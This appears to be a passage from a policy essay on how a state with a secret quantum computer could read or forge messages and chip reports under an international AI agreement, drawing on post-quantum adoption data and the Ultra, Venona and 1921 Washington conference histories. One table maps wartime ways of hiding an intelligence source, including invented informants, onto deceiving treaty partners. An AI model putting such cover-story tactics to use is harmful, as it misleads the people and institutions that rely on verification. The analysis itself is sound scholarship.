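Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many of the world's websites, publishes the most widely quoted figures on post-quantum key exchange. Early in 2024, only 2% of its connections using TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol, had post-quantum key exchange (*Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols*, 2026). By December 2026, the share was 73% of connections made by people rather than bots (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre puts the share for UK internet traffic at about 70% (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

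These figures count traffic, and a few very large companies handle most of it. The share of websites is lower. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 684,494 websites and found that the share using post-quantum key exchange by default rose from 31% in July 2025 to 49% in March 2026. Cloudflare and Fastly accounted for nearly 70% of those sites. Among sites whose owners appeared to manage their own encryption, the share was below 10%. Government services reached 38% overall, but in Canada, Germany and India fewer than 7% of government sites had switched. A ministry or treaty inspectorate that ran its own servers for security reasons could easily be among those that had not.

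Email is further behind than the web. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (Loizou and Ghadafi, 2026) surveyed 4,665 British organisations on 30 June 2026. Of those it could reach, 44.0% supported post-quantum key exchange on their websites but only 6.4% on their mail servers. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) counted server addresses, which gives a small office's server as much weight as a large one's. It found support at 9.11% of addresses for websites and 0.01% for remote desktop, which administrators use to control computers from a distance. About 43% of the servers did not support TLS 1.3, and older versions cannot carry post-quantum key exchange.

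Links between sites, which might carry model weights, have also lagged behind web traffic in adopting post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare made it generally available in its product for such links only in April 2026. Cloudflare's 73% figure covers only the connection from the visitor to Cloudflare, so even a website visit counted as protected may be unprotected between Cloudflare and the website's server.

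An inspectorate that keeps its chip registry on a large commercial platform would therefore probably have protected the web connection already, perhaps without knowing it. But a state that recorded the inspectorate's emailed inspection reports and later had a CRQC could probably still read them.

### Reading compared with forging

Suppose a member state replaces both its key exchange and its signatures in 2030, and the secret holder's quantum computer starts working in 2033. The secret holder cannot forge new reports, because verifiers no longer accept the old signatures. But it can still decrypt any vulnerable session it recorded before 2030, and the member can no longer protect those recordings.

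Reading also leaves the victim nothing to examine, because the secret holder decrypts a copy in its own building and the victim's computers and logs are unchanged. Somebody might find the tap on the cable, but states already tap cables, so this would not point to a quantum computer. A forger, by contrast, has to give a false report or certificate to someone who may keep it and compare it with other records. For a state that reads carefully, the main risk of exposure comes later, when it acts on what it has learned.

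The machine's speed may affect how its owner prefers to use it. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) argued that the owner of a slow, expensive machine would go after a few long-lived keys, such as root keys, while the owner of a fast one might only decrypt recordings, to stay undetected. Sophie Schmieg of Google compared the second case to the breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. I think the argument about slow machines fits a thief better than a state that wants to keep its machine secret. Decrypting a hundred well-chosen sessions a year could give the state a rival's best model or its negotiating instructions, with much less risk of detection than using a forged root certificate.

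One way of reading traffic does depend on forging signatures. Post-quantum key exchange protects the AES key from an eavesdropper, but the connections in Cloudflare's 73% still rely on older signatures to prove which server has answered. A state that had already recovered the server's signing key could put its own computer in the middle, pose as the server, agree a separate key with each side and read everything that passed. It would have to control part of the route during the connection, so it could not read recorded traffic this way, and it might reveal itself by changing the route or slowing the connection.

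### Why encryption changes before signatures

Engineers have good reason to replace key exchange first. If someone is recording traffic now, every year of delay exposes another year of messages, whereas nobody can forge a signature with a CRQC until one exists. A US executive order of June 2026 also puts key exchange first for the most sensitive federal systems, with a deadline at the end of 2030, followed by signatures at the end of 2031. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, say this split reflects how widely available post-quantum encryption already is. National security systems have separate deadlines between 2030 and 2033.

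Key exchange is also easier to change, because it mostly takes a software update at each end. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that the new method added about two kilobytes to each connection and typically no measurable delay. Signatures are harder to change. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest standard ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, and a connection may need several. Browsers, servers and the authorities that issue certificates also all have to support the new signatures.

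Verifiers then have to stop accepting the old signatures. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable trust anchor is left. If a verifier still accepts one elliptic-curve root key, a forger can use that key, however many post-quantum keys the verifier also accepts. Progress has been slow. Neither Wickramasinghe and colleagues nor Loizou and Ghadafi found any post-quantum signatures in their surveys. Cloudflare hopes to be ready to issue post-quantum certificates by the end of March 2027, but it still needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

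AI chips will probably take longer. An operator can update the software that handles a data centre's connections, but the identity key in a chip's fuses and the licence key in its mask ROM last as long as the chip. A chip sold in 2028 with elliptic-curve keys might still be in use in 2034. The manufacturer might be able to send existing chips new firmware that generates ML-DSA keys. But it would have to identify each chip by its old key before certifying the new one, so it would need to finish before anyone had a CRQC. If a state kept its CRQC secret, the manufacturer would not know whether it had finished in time.

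By the early 2030s, a member's reports might travel through sessions that the secret holder could not decrypt, while the chips still signed the reports with keys that it could recover. Reading is the safer use of the quantum computer, but it would increasingly be limited to old recordings and the traffic of states that had been slow to upgrade. To interfere with a well-protected rival's current reports, the secret holder would have to forge something and risk discovery.

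### Would a quantum lead open everything?

Some American policymakers and commentators have said that the first country to have a powerful quantum computer could read any of its rivals' state secrets. In *Quantum Computing and Cryptography*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Tibbetts (2019) calls this and two related claims "considerably overstated". He argues that AES-256 would remain secure and that new public-key methods would replace RSA and elliptic curves. After that change, a rival with a quantum computer would find American messages as hard to read as before.

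Tibbetts is right that a state with a lead in quantum computing could not read everything, and if anything he overestimates the threat to shared-key encryption. He thinks a large array of computers could break AES-128, because Grover's algorithm cuts the search to 2^64 steps. But at a million steps a second, one quantum computer would take about 585,000 years to finish that search, and a million of them sharing it would still take about 585 years.

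Tibbetts sees the main danger in old recordings of encrypted traffic. American rules let officials classify information for 25 years, and the National Security Agency (NSA) told contractors that such information could remain useful to a rival for up to 30. The agency also said that new cryptography often takes 20 years to reach all national security systems. Counting from the expected completion of the new standards in 2024, Tibbetts warned that some systems might still be vulnerable in 2044. As a partial defence, he suggested decoy networks full of worthless encrypted data. These could work quite well against a machine that needed days to decrypt each session, but much less well against a fast one.

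He deliberately leaves signatures out of his paper because, he argues, only confidentiality has to last for decades. This is reasonable in a paper about espionage, but it is a large omission for an AI agreement, because members rely on signatures to know whether reports are true, and a key built into a chip may have to stay safe for many years.

Since 2019 both the defence and the attack have advanced faster than he expected. The United States published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, as planned, and most of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles moved to post-quantum key exchange within about two years. The new methods have held up so far. In late November 2026 Anthropic published new mathematics on the problems that these methods rely on, and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concluded that the attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist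 and would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

In spring 2026, the company Oratomic estimated that a machine with only 10,000 qubits could break P-256, and Google announced a much faster algorithm for the same task. Cloudflare had typically expected a codebreaking machine after 2035, but now takes seriously the possibility of one by 2030. Google kept its algorithm secret and Oratomic left out important details, so outsiders will find it harder to judge how close anyone is to building such a machine. The NSA's warning in December about an undisclosed discovery may mean the danger is closer still. Valsorda infers that someone may be able to decrypt old sessions protected by P-256 or X25519 much sooner than expected, possibly without a quantum computer.

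## The declassified record of Ultra and Venona

A state that secretly owned a quantum computer would have to decide how far to act on the messages it decrypted, and its rivals would have to work out how their secrets were being exposed. Governments have faced both problems before. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. From 1943 to 1980, American codebreakers, later joined by the British, worked on Soviet cables in a programme called Venona. The public learned about Ultra only in the 1970s and did not see the Venona decrypts until 1995.

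### How the Allies read Enigma

When an Enigma operator typed a letter, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through a set of rotors and back, and lit up a substitute letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing. The sender and receiver set up their machines identically from a printed list of daily settings. The German army and air force version had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings: 60 ways to choose and order three rotors out of five, 17,576 starting positions, and about 150 trillion ways to plug in ten cables.

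Polish mathematicians first read Enigma in the 1930s by exploiting the way operators sent their message keys. According to AirVectors' *British Codebreakers In World War II*, each operator chose three random letters as the key for his message and enciphered them twice at the start, in case of errors in transmission. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

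The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park came to rely on cribs, which are guesses at words in a message. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, which helped show where a guess could fit. Suppose an analyst expects the word WETTER ("weather") in the text KWRTEHNQ. It cannot start at the first letter, because a T would line up with a T, or at the second, because a W would line up with a W. It could start at the third, where every pair differs. Machines called bombes then tested the rotor settings and rejected any that would have required the plugboard to connect one letter to two others. This check removed the need to test each plugboard setting separately, so a bombe had to try only about a million rotor settings (60 × 17,576) rather than 10^20 combinations of rotor and plugboard settings.

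The British broke some German air force ciphers as early as April 1940 but did not break the naval ones until the war was 21 months old, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Even in March 1944, Bletchley Park solved the keys for only just over half of the more than 100,000 messages it worked on, not counting naval Enigma. It solved 62% of air force traffic but 30% of the army's (Ratcliff, *Delusions of Intelligence*). A new machine part, a more careful operator or a lack of good cribs could stop the codebreakers from reading a cipher, so they had every reason to keep the Germans from making changes.

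### Who was allowed to know

The Allies protected Ultra first by limiting who received it. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified study for the American board that oversaw communications intelligence, sets out the rules. In the capitals, Ultra went only to officials who absolutely needed it for their duties, and each had to sign a special oath. In the field, it normally went no lower than the headquarters of an army or its air or naval equivalent, where the usual recipients were the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Lower units received orders based on Ultra but not the intelligence itself.

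British-controlled Special Liaison Units carried the messages to these headquarters. About 28 officers, mostly lawyers in civilian life, served at some point as Ultra representatives in the American commands in Europe. They briefed their commanders in a guarded tent or trailer. Each signed for every message, then destroyed it or returned it for destruction, according to a summary of their reports that the NSA later released.

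These precautions delayed the intelligence. Some headquarters shared a liaison unit with another command many miles away, so their representatives had to drive there and could collect messages only once a day. Army headquarters also had to use one-time pads, a very secure but laborious method of encryption, because of an old fear that the enemy might overrun them. A station with cipher machines could handle at least three times as much traffic with the same staff. The representatives thought the delays from shared units had made Ultra less valuable and might sometimes have stopped commanders from using it.

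Allies outside the arrangement received very little. French units under American command got no Ultra, but American officers who had it guided the French units' operations, and USCIB concluded that the French were therefore not much worse off without it. When China pressed for access, the US Navy set up a separate unit there with about a hundred Americans and as many Chinese. The unit got no technical help from other American codebreakers and solved only some low-level Japanese codes. A state with a secret quantum computer could treat its allies similarly, directing a joint inspection to the right building without telling its partners why.

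### How they disguised the source

The Allies also had to protect their source when they acted on the intelligence. If bombers arrived at a secret rendezvous an hour after a German signal had named it, the Germans might guess that the Allies were reading their signals. USCIB lists five main ways commanders avoided giving the source away. Each has a plausible counterpart in an AI agreement.

| Wartime method | Possible version under an AI agreement |
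|---|---|
| Fly reconnaissance over the target before attacking | Photograph a data centre by satellite before asking about it |
| Pass the information on as a prisoner's statement, a sighting or a spy's report, invented if necessary | Say that an employee had come forward |
| Credit a less secret source that could have supplied the same fact | Point to customs records or electricity use |
| Put the conclusion in a general assessment and leave out its basis | Add the site to a routine list of places to inspect |
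| Leave exact times, places and targets of enemy operations out of orders | Ask to inspect several sites when only one matters |

The disguises also worked on the Allies' own people. Lewis Powell, later a US Supreme Court justice, was an intelligence officer in North Africa before he learned about Ultra. He recalled in *ULTRA Memoir* that he had assumed some of his information came from British Coastal Command reconnaissance aircraft, as it often did. The British also invented a master spy called Boniface, with a network of agents across Germany, and credited him with much of what Bletchley Park had read (doc.surf's *Ultra cryptography*).

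People may not believe intelligence if they do not know where it came from. Teaching History 100's *Enigma cipher machine* notes that some British commanders did not take the early Enigma intelligence seriously. Churchill seems to have seen this problem. Commanders normally received only summaries, but on 4 May 1941 he sent General Wavell, his commander in the Middle East, the text of a decrypt about exhausted German troops near Tobruk, because he thought it more impressive than a paraphrase (Finest Hour, 2011).

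Sometimes the Allies could not use the intelligence because they could not come up with a cover story in time, according to Teaching History 100. American officers worked under a regulation, since declassified by the NSA, that "momentary tactical advantage is seldom worth the risk of compromising the source", on the grounds that losing the source would affect operations on every front. The rule is well documented, but it is hard to say how often commanders gave up an attack because of it, since there are few records of attacks that were never ordered.

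### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

The best-known story of a government forgoing an operation to protect its codebreaking is probably false. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed much of the centre of Coventry. F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped organise the distribution of Ultra, wrote in 1974 that Churchill had known the target hours in advance and had chosen not to evacuate the city so that the Germans would not suspect Britain was reading Enigma.

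Decrypts had warned the British of a large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but analysts had not identified the target city from them. Churchill returned to London that afternoon because he expected the bombers there. If he had known the target, he would also have had a believable cover story for acting on it, since British aircraft were already tracking the radio beams that guided German bombers.

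Winterbotham wrote largely from memory. GlobalSpec's *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* recommends his book on how the Allies delivered and protected Ultra, but warns that it contains the errors typical of recollection. The Coventry story is therefore poor evidence that a state would let a city be bombed to protect a source. The documented rules support the weaker claim that commanders would delay an attack, disguise the intelligence behind it or occasionally call it off.

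### Why the German navy trusted Enigma

The Germans noticed that the Allies knew too much. They lost supply ships at remote meeting points and found convoys steering around their submarines, and they repeatedly investigated whether the Allies were reading their signals. Every investigation concluded that the ciphers were secure (Ratcliff).

In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff examined several surviving investigations by the German navy and found that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider fairly obvious signs that the Allies were reading Enigma. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, superior Allied radar and other equipment for locating submarines. These explanations were partly true, because Allied radar and radio direction-finding did locate submarines. When an aircraft appeared over a U-boat, its crew could not tell whether radar or a decrypt had brought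 it there. The Allies also sent reconnaissance flights to hide their use of decrypts, which made the real source even harder to identify.

The tests of the cipher itself also failed to reveal the danger. According to Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), the investigators never tried to break real radio traffic. They tested Enigma under artificial conditions and concentrated on the statistics, which convinced them that it was secure (Ratcliff, *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, 2003). Trying all 1.6 × 10^20 settings at a million a second would take about five million years, but Bletchley Park did not try every setting. Its methods depended on operators' habits, such as starting a weather report with the same words every morning. Investigators would have found those habits in real messages, but would probably not have thought to include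 them in artificial ones.

The Germans did little even when they had direct evidence that Enigma had been broken. In 1939 they found documents, including decrypted messages, showing that a Polish organisation had been reading Enigma before the war. Neither the papers nor interrogations revealed how the Poles had done it, and the Germans changed some of their procedures and dropped the matter (Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*). In 1943 more evidence of the Polish success emerged, along with strong signs that the Allies were reading naval Enigma. That August the U-boat command logged a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading its secret signals. It took little action, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of Ratcliff's book.

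The German investigators had some excuse. They could not see how anyone could break the cipher, their other explanations were partly right, and replacing thousands of machines mid-war would have been very disruptive. If the negotiating positions of a member of an AI agreement kept reaching a rival, that member would probably reason similarly and look for a spy or a hacked laptop long before it suspected its elliptic-curve keys. That would usually be right, because spies and hackers cause a lot of leaks.

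### Enigma after the war

Britain and the United States kept Ultra secret for almost three decades after Germany surrendered. One popular explanation is that other countries still used Enigma. In *Quantum Computing's Cyber-Threat to National Security*, Grobman (2020), then chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, writes that dozens of governments inherited the machines and used them for decades, while Britain and America read their messages. He suggests that a rival with a quantum computer might keep it secret for the same reason.

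The story is plausible, but the evidence for "dozens" of governments is weak, and Grobman names none of them. A historian would need to show that particular governments used Enigma for important messages and that British or American agencies read them. The long silence does not prove the claim either, because Britain and the United States had other reasons to say nothing. They were attacking newer cipher machines with related methods, and an announcement would have encouraged everyone to improve their security. Western agencies did read messages from many governments that bought machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG, and that case is much better documented.

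The journalist Malcolm Muggeridge mentioned in his memoirs in 1973 that Britain had broken Enigma, as GlobalSpec notes, but far more people learned of it in 1974 from Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret*. According to Times Higher Education, Germany's wartime code makers accepted only then that the Allies had read Enigma messages, although they had had 29 years to reconsider since losing the war and had no secrets left to protect.

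### How reused pads exposed Soviet cables

Venona was a US Army project to decrypt Soviet cables, made possible by a mistake at a Soviet printing centre. Soviet officials in the United States sent the cables to Moscow by commercial telegraph, and the Army kept copies. In February 1943 it assigned Gene Grabeel to start studying them at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking centre in Virginia. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a history that the CIA and the NSA published with many of the original documents, reports that the colonel who ordered the work worried that Moscow might make a separate peace with Germany.

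The cables had two layers of protection. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down a four-digit number. He then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad, a booklet whose only other copy was with the recipient. He added digit by digit without carrying, so 7 + 9 gave 6. Without the pad, an eavesdropper could learn nothing from the result, because any code number could have produced it. This remains true however much computing power the eavesdropper has, as long as nobody uses a page twice.

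In early 1942, for reasons that are still unclear, the centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different pads. The example below uses invented numbers to show what happened when two clerks used copies of the same page.

| | First cable | Second cable |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 2745 | 8163 |
| Pad digits | 5918 | 5918 |
| Digits sent | 7653 | 3071 |

An analyst who subtracts the second group sent from the first, without borrowing, gets 4682. Subtracting the code numbers the same way gives the same answer, because the pad digits cancel out, so the analyst can test guesses. If 2745 is a common code number and the first cable contains it in this position, the pad digits must be 5918, and the code number in the second cable must be 8163. If 8163 is also common, the guess is probably right. One match could be luck, but a page held 60 groups of five digits, and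 a wrong guess would soon produce nonsense.

Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found the first duplicate pages in the autumn of 1943 in cables about trade. A year later his colleagues found that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had used pages that matched those in the trade cables. To work out what the code numbers meant, Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed the KGB's codebook from the way the numbers appeared in the messages. In late 1946 he solved the part that clerks used to spell out English words, and that December he read a 1944 cable that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

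### How much they could read

Analysts could read only cables that used the same pad pages as other cables in their collection. NSA's *Venona*, a formerly secret internal history, counts the KGB's cables from New York to Moscow. Some of the totals are estimates, and a translation might cover only part of a cable.

| Year | Cables sent | Cables with matching pad pages | Translations | Translations as a share of cables sent |
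|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 1,277 | Very few | 23 | 1.8% |
| 1943 | 1,356 | 479 | 205 | 15% |
| 1944 | 860 | 601 | 418 | 49% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | 87 | 51 | 4% |

Analysts had less success on other links. They translated 36 of the 2,338 cables that the KGB sent from Washington in 1945. Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, later wrote that they had read less than 1% of all traffic. The NSA's historian calls this figure seriously misleading for the American links, although it was close for Washington. The programme produced about 3,000 translations in total, many with gaps, according to the NSA's *Venona Story*.

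Analysts never read the Venona cables in real time, and they first translated some of them more than 30 years after they were sent. But many of the spies mentioned in the cables were still in their jobs when the first decrypts appeared, and some still had access to secrets. A state that used a quantum computer to decrypt old recordings of its rivals' treaty messages might also find information that was still useful.

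### How Moscow found out

Soviet intelligence learned of the American effort from human sources, at first through rumours. In 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet code. That year Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer spying for Moscow, reported that British codebreakers had turned to Soviet ciphers.

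On 1 May 1944 the KGB changed how its clerks marked which pad page they had used. Benson and Warner suspect that the change was cosmetic and meant to satisfy worried superiors. It made the system easier to break, because the page numbers were no longer disguised, which helped analysts find duplicates. The Soviet cryptographers presumably still believed that every page was unique, so a vague warning gave them no reason to check their printers.

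The KGB had a better source in William Weisband, who was born in Egypt to Russian parents and had worked for it since the 1930s. He joined the Russian section at Arlington Hall in 1945 as a language adviser and could go almost anywhere in it. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists. By 1947 Weisband could have told Moscow that the Americans were reading KGB cables. Philby arrived in Washington in autumn 1949 as a British liaison officer and regularly received translations as part of his job.

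Moscow could not retrieve the cables, and its missions had already used most of the duplicated pages, but it could warn its agents. From October 1949 it told Americans who had dealt with the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico, and some of his other contacts escaped. In May 1951, after the investigators had narrowed their search for a spy in the British Foreign Office to Donald Maclean, he fled to the Soviet Union.

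The Americans discovered Weisband only in 1950, when another Soviet agent whom Venona had helped to identify told the FBI about him. They never prosecuted him for espionage, but he went to prison for a year for failing to appear before a grand jury. Benson and Warner point out that both sides had ended up with a source they were afraid to expose. Moscow could not use everything Philby told it without putting him at risk.

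Spies gave both Germany in 1943 and the Soviet Union after 1945 their clearest warnings that someone was reading their messages. Neither state worked this out from its own losses. Germany did little about its agent's report, while the Soviet Union had an agent working among the codebreakers. A state with a secret quantum computer would have to worry more about its own engineers and translators revealing the secret than about rivals inferring it from their losses.

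### Evidence the FBI could not use

Codebreakers at Arlington Hall could see that Soviet spies had worked in the American government, but US law barred the Army from police work. The Army therefore shared the decrypts with the FBI, on condition that the bureau never make them public or use them in court (Hatch, 2022). The FBI could use a decrypt to choose whom to investigate, but it had to find other evidence for a conviction.

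Venona decrypts sometimes led investigators to evidence they could use in court. In September 1949 the FBI identified Klaus Fuchs because a decrypted cable quoted a paper he had written. His answers to British interrogators led to his courier, Harry Gold, who led investigators to David Greenglass, a soldier at the Los Alamos laboratory. Greenglass implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Gold and Greenglass could testify before a jury without revealing that anyone had read a Soviet cable.

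Hiding the source worked less well in the case of Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst and the first person arrested because of a Venona lead. FBI agents planted documents for her to find and caught her with them in March 1949, when she was with a Soviet official. At her trial, they could not say why they had suspected her. Robert Lamphere, the FBI's liaison with the codebreakers, testified that the lead came from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. Appeals courts overturned both of her convictions.

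Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, was never charged. A 1944 cable described his recruitment, and FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess. Benson and Warner think the government did not prosecute him because it would have had to reveal Venona to make its case.

### The Belmont memorandum

In a memorandum of 1 February 1956, Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, considered whether the government could use the decrypts in court. He did not want the Soviets to learn how much the Americans had read, and he doubted that the decrypts would stand up at trial. The memorandum, which The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* quotes at length, stayed secret until the late 1990s.

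He expected defence lawyers to object that the cables were hearsay, since they contained only what a Soviet officer had told Moscow about the defendant. If a judge admitted them anyway, the government would have to rely on codebreakers as expert witnesses, who would have to explain the gaps, their assumptions and why they might still revise almost any part of a translation. Most people in the cables also appeared only under cover names. The KGB changed these names fairly often and could use the same name for two different people.

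Belmont gave an example of how easily a partly decrypted cable could mislead investigators. A cable of May 1944 seemed to describe an agent called Antenna, who was 25, belonged to the Communist Party, had studied at Cooper Union in New York and had worked for the Army Signal Corps. Another cable showed that his wife was called Ethel. The FBI found a man named Joseph Weichbrod who fitted all of this, but later established that Antenna was Julius Rosenberg. When analysts recovered more of the May cable, they found that it was a request to recruit someone else, Alfred Sarant, whom Antenna had suggested.

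The Nation argues that the government kept the decrypts out of court because they were unreliable, and that secrecy was a cover story. Benson and Warner put more weight on secrecy. They think military leaders saw any advantage over Soviet codes as too valuable to give up during the Korean War, even if Moscow already knew about it. The memorandum gives both reasons, and they reinforced each other because the codebreakers could have answered the defence's objections only by explaining their methods in open court, which the government most wanted to avoid.

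### What the public did not know

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Americans argued about Soviet espionage while a few officials had Venona decrypts that might have settled parts of the argument. President Truman dismissed the accusations against the former State Department official Alger Hiss as a "red herring". He may never have been told about the decrypts, since no definite evidence has emerged that anyone briefed him. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused many federal workers on flimsy grounds. Defenders of the accused correctly suspected that the government was hiding something, but the hidden evidence often supported the prosecution.

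The secrecy also caused trouble inside the intelligence agencies. Officers who did not know about Venona had no good way to judge the old spy cases, and some dismissed them as hysteria. Some who did know drew the opposite conclusion and spent much of the 1960s searching for other Soviet agents.

The government released the first 49 Venona translations in July 1995 and nearly all the rest over the following year. The FBI had taken about two years to identify Rosenberg as the agent in the cables, and the public did not see them for another four decades (History News Network), by which time most of the people involved were dead.

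People still disagreed about what the Venona cables proved after they were published. Haynes and Klehr, in *Venona*, conclude that many senior American officials knowingly helped Soviet intelligence, among them Harry Dexter White, the second most powerful official at the Treasury. The Nation accepts that the cables are genuine and that some government employees passed information to Moscow, but it objects to treating every name in them as proof of guilt. The FBI had used statements from former Soviet agents to identify people in the cables, so it was partly circular to treat the cables as confirming those statements. The NSA's internal history opens by warning that a name in the traffic is not certain proof that the person worked for Soviet intelligence.

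### A decrypt as proof in an AI agreement

A state that learned of a rival's illegal training run from decrypted messages would have much the same problem as the FBI. It would know where to look but could not tell the agreement's other members how it knew. It could quietly suggest an inspection of the right building, as the FBI used Venona to choose its suspects. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the rival had already moved the work, the state would have to drop the matter or reveal its source. Governments occasionally publish a decrypted message, as with the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, but usually with a false account of how they got it.

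The secret holder would have a further difficulty in proving that messages it had decrypted with a quantum computer were authentic. If it published the private key from one of its rival's sessions, anyone could check that it matched the public key the rival had sent, which would be far more convincing than a Venona translation. But this would mainly show that someone could break elliptic-curve keys. It would not prove what the rival had written, because anyone who recovers a session's AES keys can also use them to encrypt false messages. Other members could confirm the text only if they had recorded the session themselves and could check that the recordings matched.

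### How far the comparison goes

Ultra and Venona both involved reading secret messages, not forging signatures, and Enigma messages carried no signatures. German investigators had to infer whether their messages were being read from lost ships and convoys that escaped attack, whereas a state falsely accused with a forged attestation would have the forgery itself and know it was false. Germany's failure to detect the codebreaking is therefore a better guide to how long a state could read treaty messages unnoticed than to how long it could forge chip reports.

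Both break-ins also depended on mistakes, such as repeated message keys and duplicated pads, whereas a CRQC would work even against a state that followed every procedure. The Germans could not see how anyone would break Enigma, but every government today can read how Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic-curve keys. Investigators might now clear P-256 because they believed nobody had yet built a large enough quantum computer, which would be much harder to test than a claim about the number of possible keys. They would be unlikely to clear it just because it has too many keys to try.

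Generalising from Ultra and Venona is also risky because they are cases that governments eventually chose to declassify. Both secrets belonged mainly to Britain and the United States, and both make their codebreakers look brilliant. Cases where the victim quickly noticed and changed its cipher probably left thin files that few historians have read, and the files on cases where the victim never noticed may still be secret. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind there are, so we cannot use Ultra and Venona to estimate how often such a secret lasts.

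## Codebreaking between parties to arms talks

A state that secretly had a quantum codebreaker while party to an AI agreement would be reading the messages of governments with which it also wanted to make and keep a deal. Its position would differ from that of the Allies, who read Enigma messages to win a war, and the Venona codebreakers, who were looking for spies. Several governments have read others' messages while negotiating with them or accusing them, and enough of the files are now open to judge roughly what they gained.

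### Japan's instructions at Washington

In November 1921 nine countries met in Washington, where the three largest naval powers hoped to avoid a race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened with a surprise proposal that the United States scrap 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25, leaving fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan wanted 10:7 against the Americans. According to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2016), naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

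Hughes was reading Japanese telegrams decoded by a small office in New York, which the State and War Departments secretly funded and which later became famous as the American Black Chamber. Its head, Herbert Yardley, a former telegraph operator, had promised in July 1919 to solve the Japanese diplomatic code within a year or resign. He solved it in five months, although neither he nor anyone on his staff knew Japanese (*The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*).

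The bureau's best-known decrypt was a telegram of 28 November 1921, which it translated on 2 December. In it, Tokyo told Admiral Kato, the head of its delegation, to avoid a clash with Britain and America. It also specified what concessions he could make. The table follows Markle (1985), *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*. The tonnages assume the 525,000-ton limit that the treaty eventually set for American battleships.

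| Japan's position, in order of preference | Ratio | Japanese tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand | 10:7 | 367,500 |
| First fallback | 10:6.5 | 341,250 |
| Second fallback, with Japan keeping its new battleship *Mutsu* and a freeze or cut in Pacific fortifications | 10:6 | 315,000 |
| Hughes's proposal as it stood, which Tokyo hoped to avoid | 10:6 | 315,000 |

By 12 December Japan had accepted 10:6. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to add to their fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, and a few days later they let Japan keep the *Mutsu*. Yardley compared the talks to playing stud poker after seeing the other player's hidden card. But Hughes did not push Japan to its last position, and the final terms were almost exactly Tokyo's second fallback.

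### Would Japan have settled anyway?

Japan would probably have accepted the ratio without any codebreaking. Ferris points out that Britain and the United States both demanded 10:6 from strong positions, and that *The New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would yield. Japan also needed to save money, because warships were taking up to a third of its national budget. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Prime Minister Takahashi wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on infrastructure and education.

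Hughes also had sources other than the decrypts. His ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, had reported by 23 November that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and that he saw no reason for large concessions to Kato. On 1 December, the day before Yardley's staff translated the famous telegram, Kato told the British delegate Arthur Balfour that a freeze on Pacific bases would help Japan accept the ratio, and agreed that Balfour could tell Hughes. Hughes therefore learned of the eventual bargain through open diplomacy at about the same time as he read of it in the decrypts. Markle concludes that the decrypts confirmed Hughes's position but did not change it, since he had proposed 10:6 on the first day and never moved from it.

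David Kahn, Yardley's biographer, gives the decrypts more credit. He argues that Hughes had the nerve to hold out because he knew Japan would compromise. The historian Rhodri Jeffreys-Jones, reviewing Kahn's book in *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* (Times Higher Education, 2005), calls large claims of this kind conjecture. Kahn could still be right about Hughes's nerve. Statesmen seldom write down which piece of intelligence persuaded them, as Ferris notes, and many of the bureau's records no longer exist.

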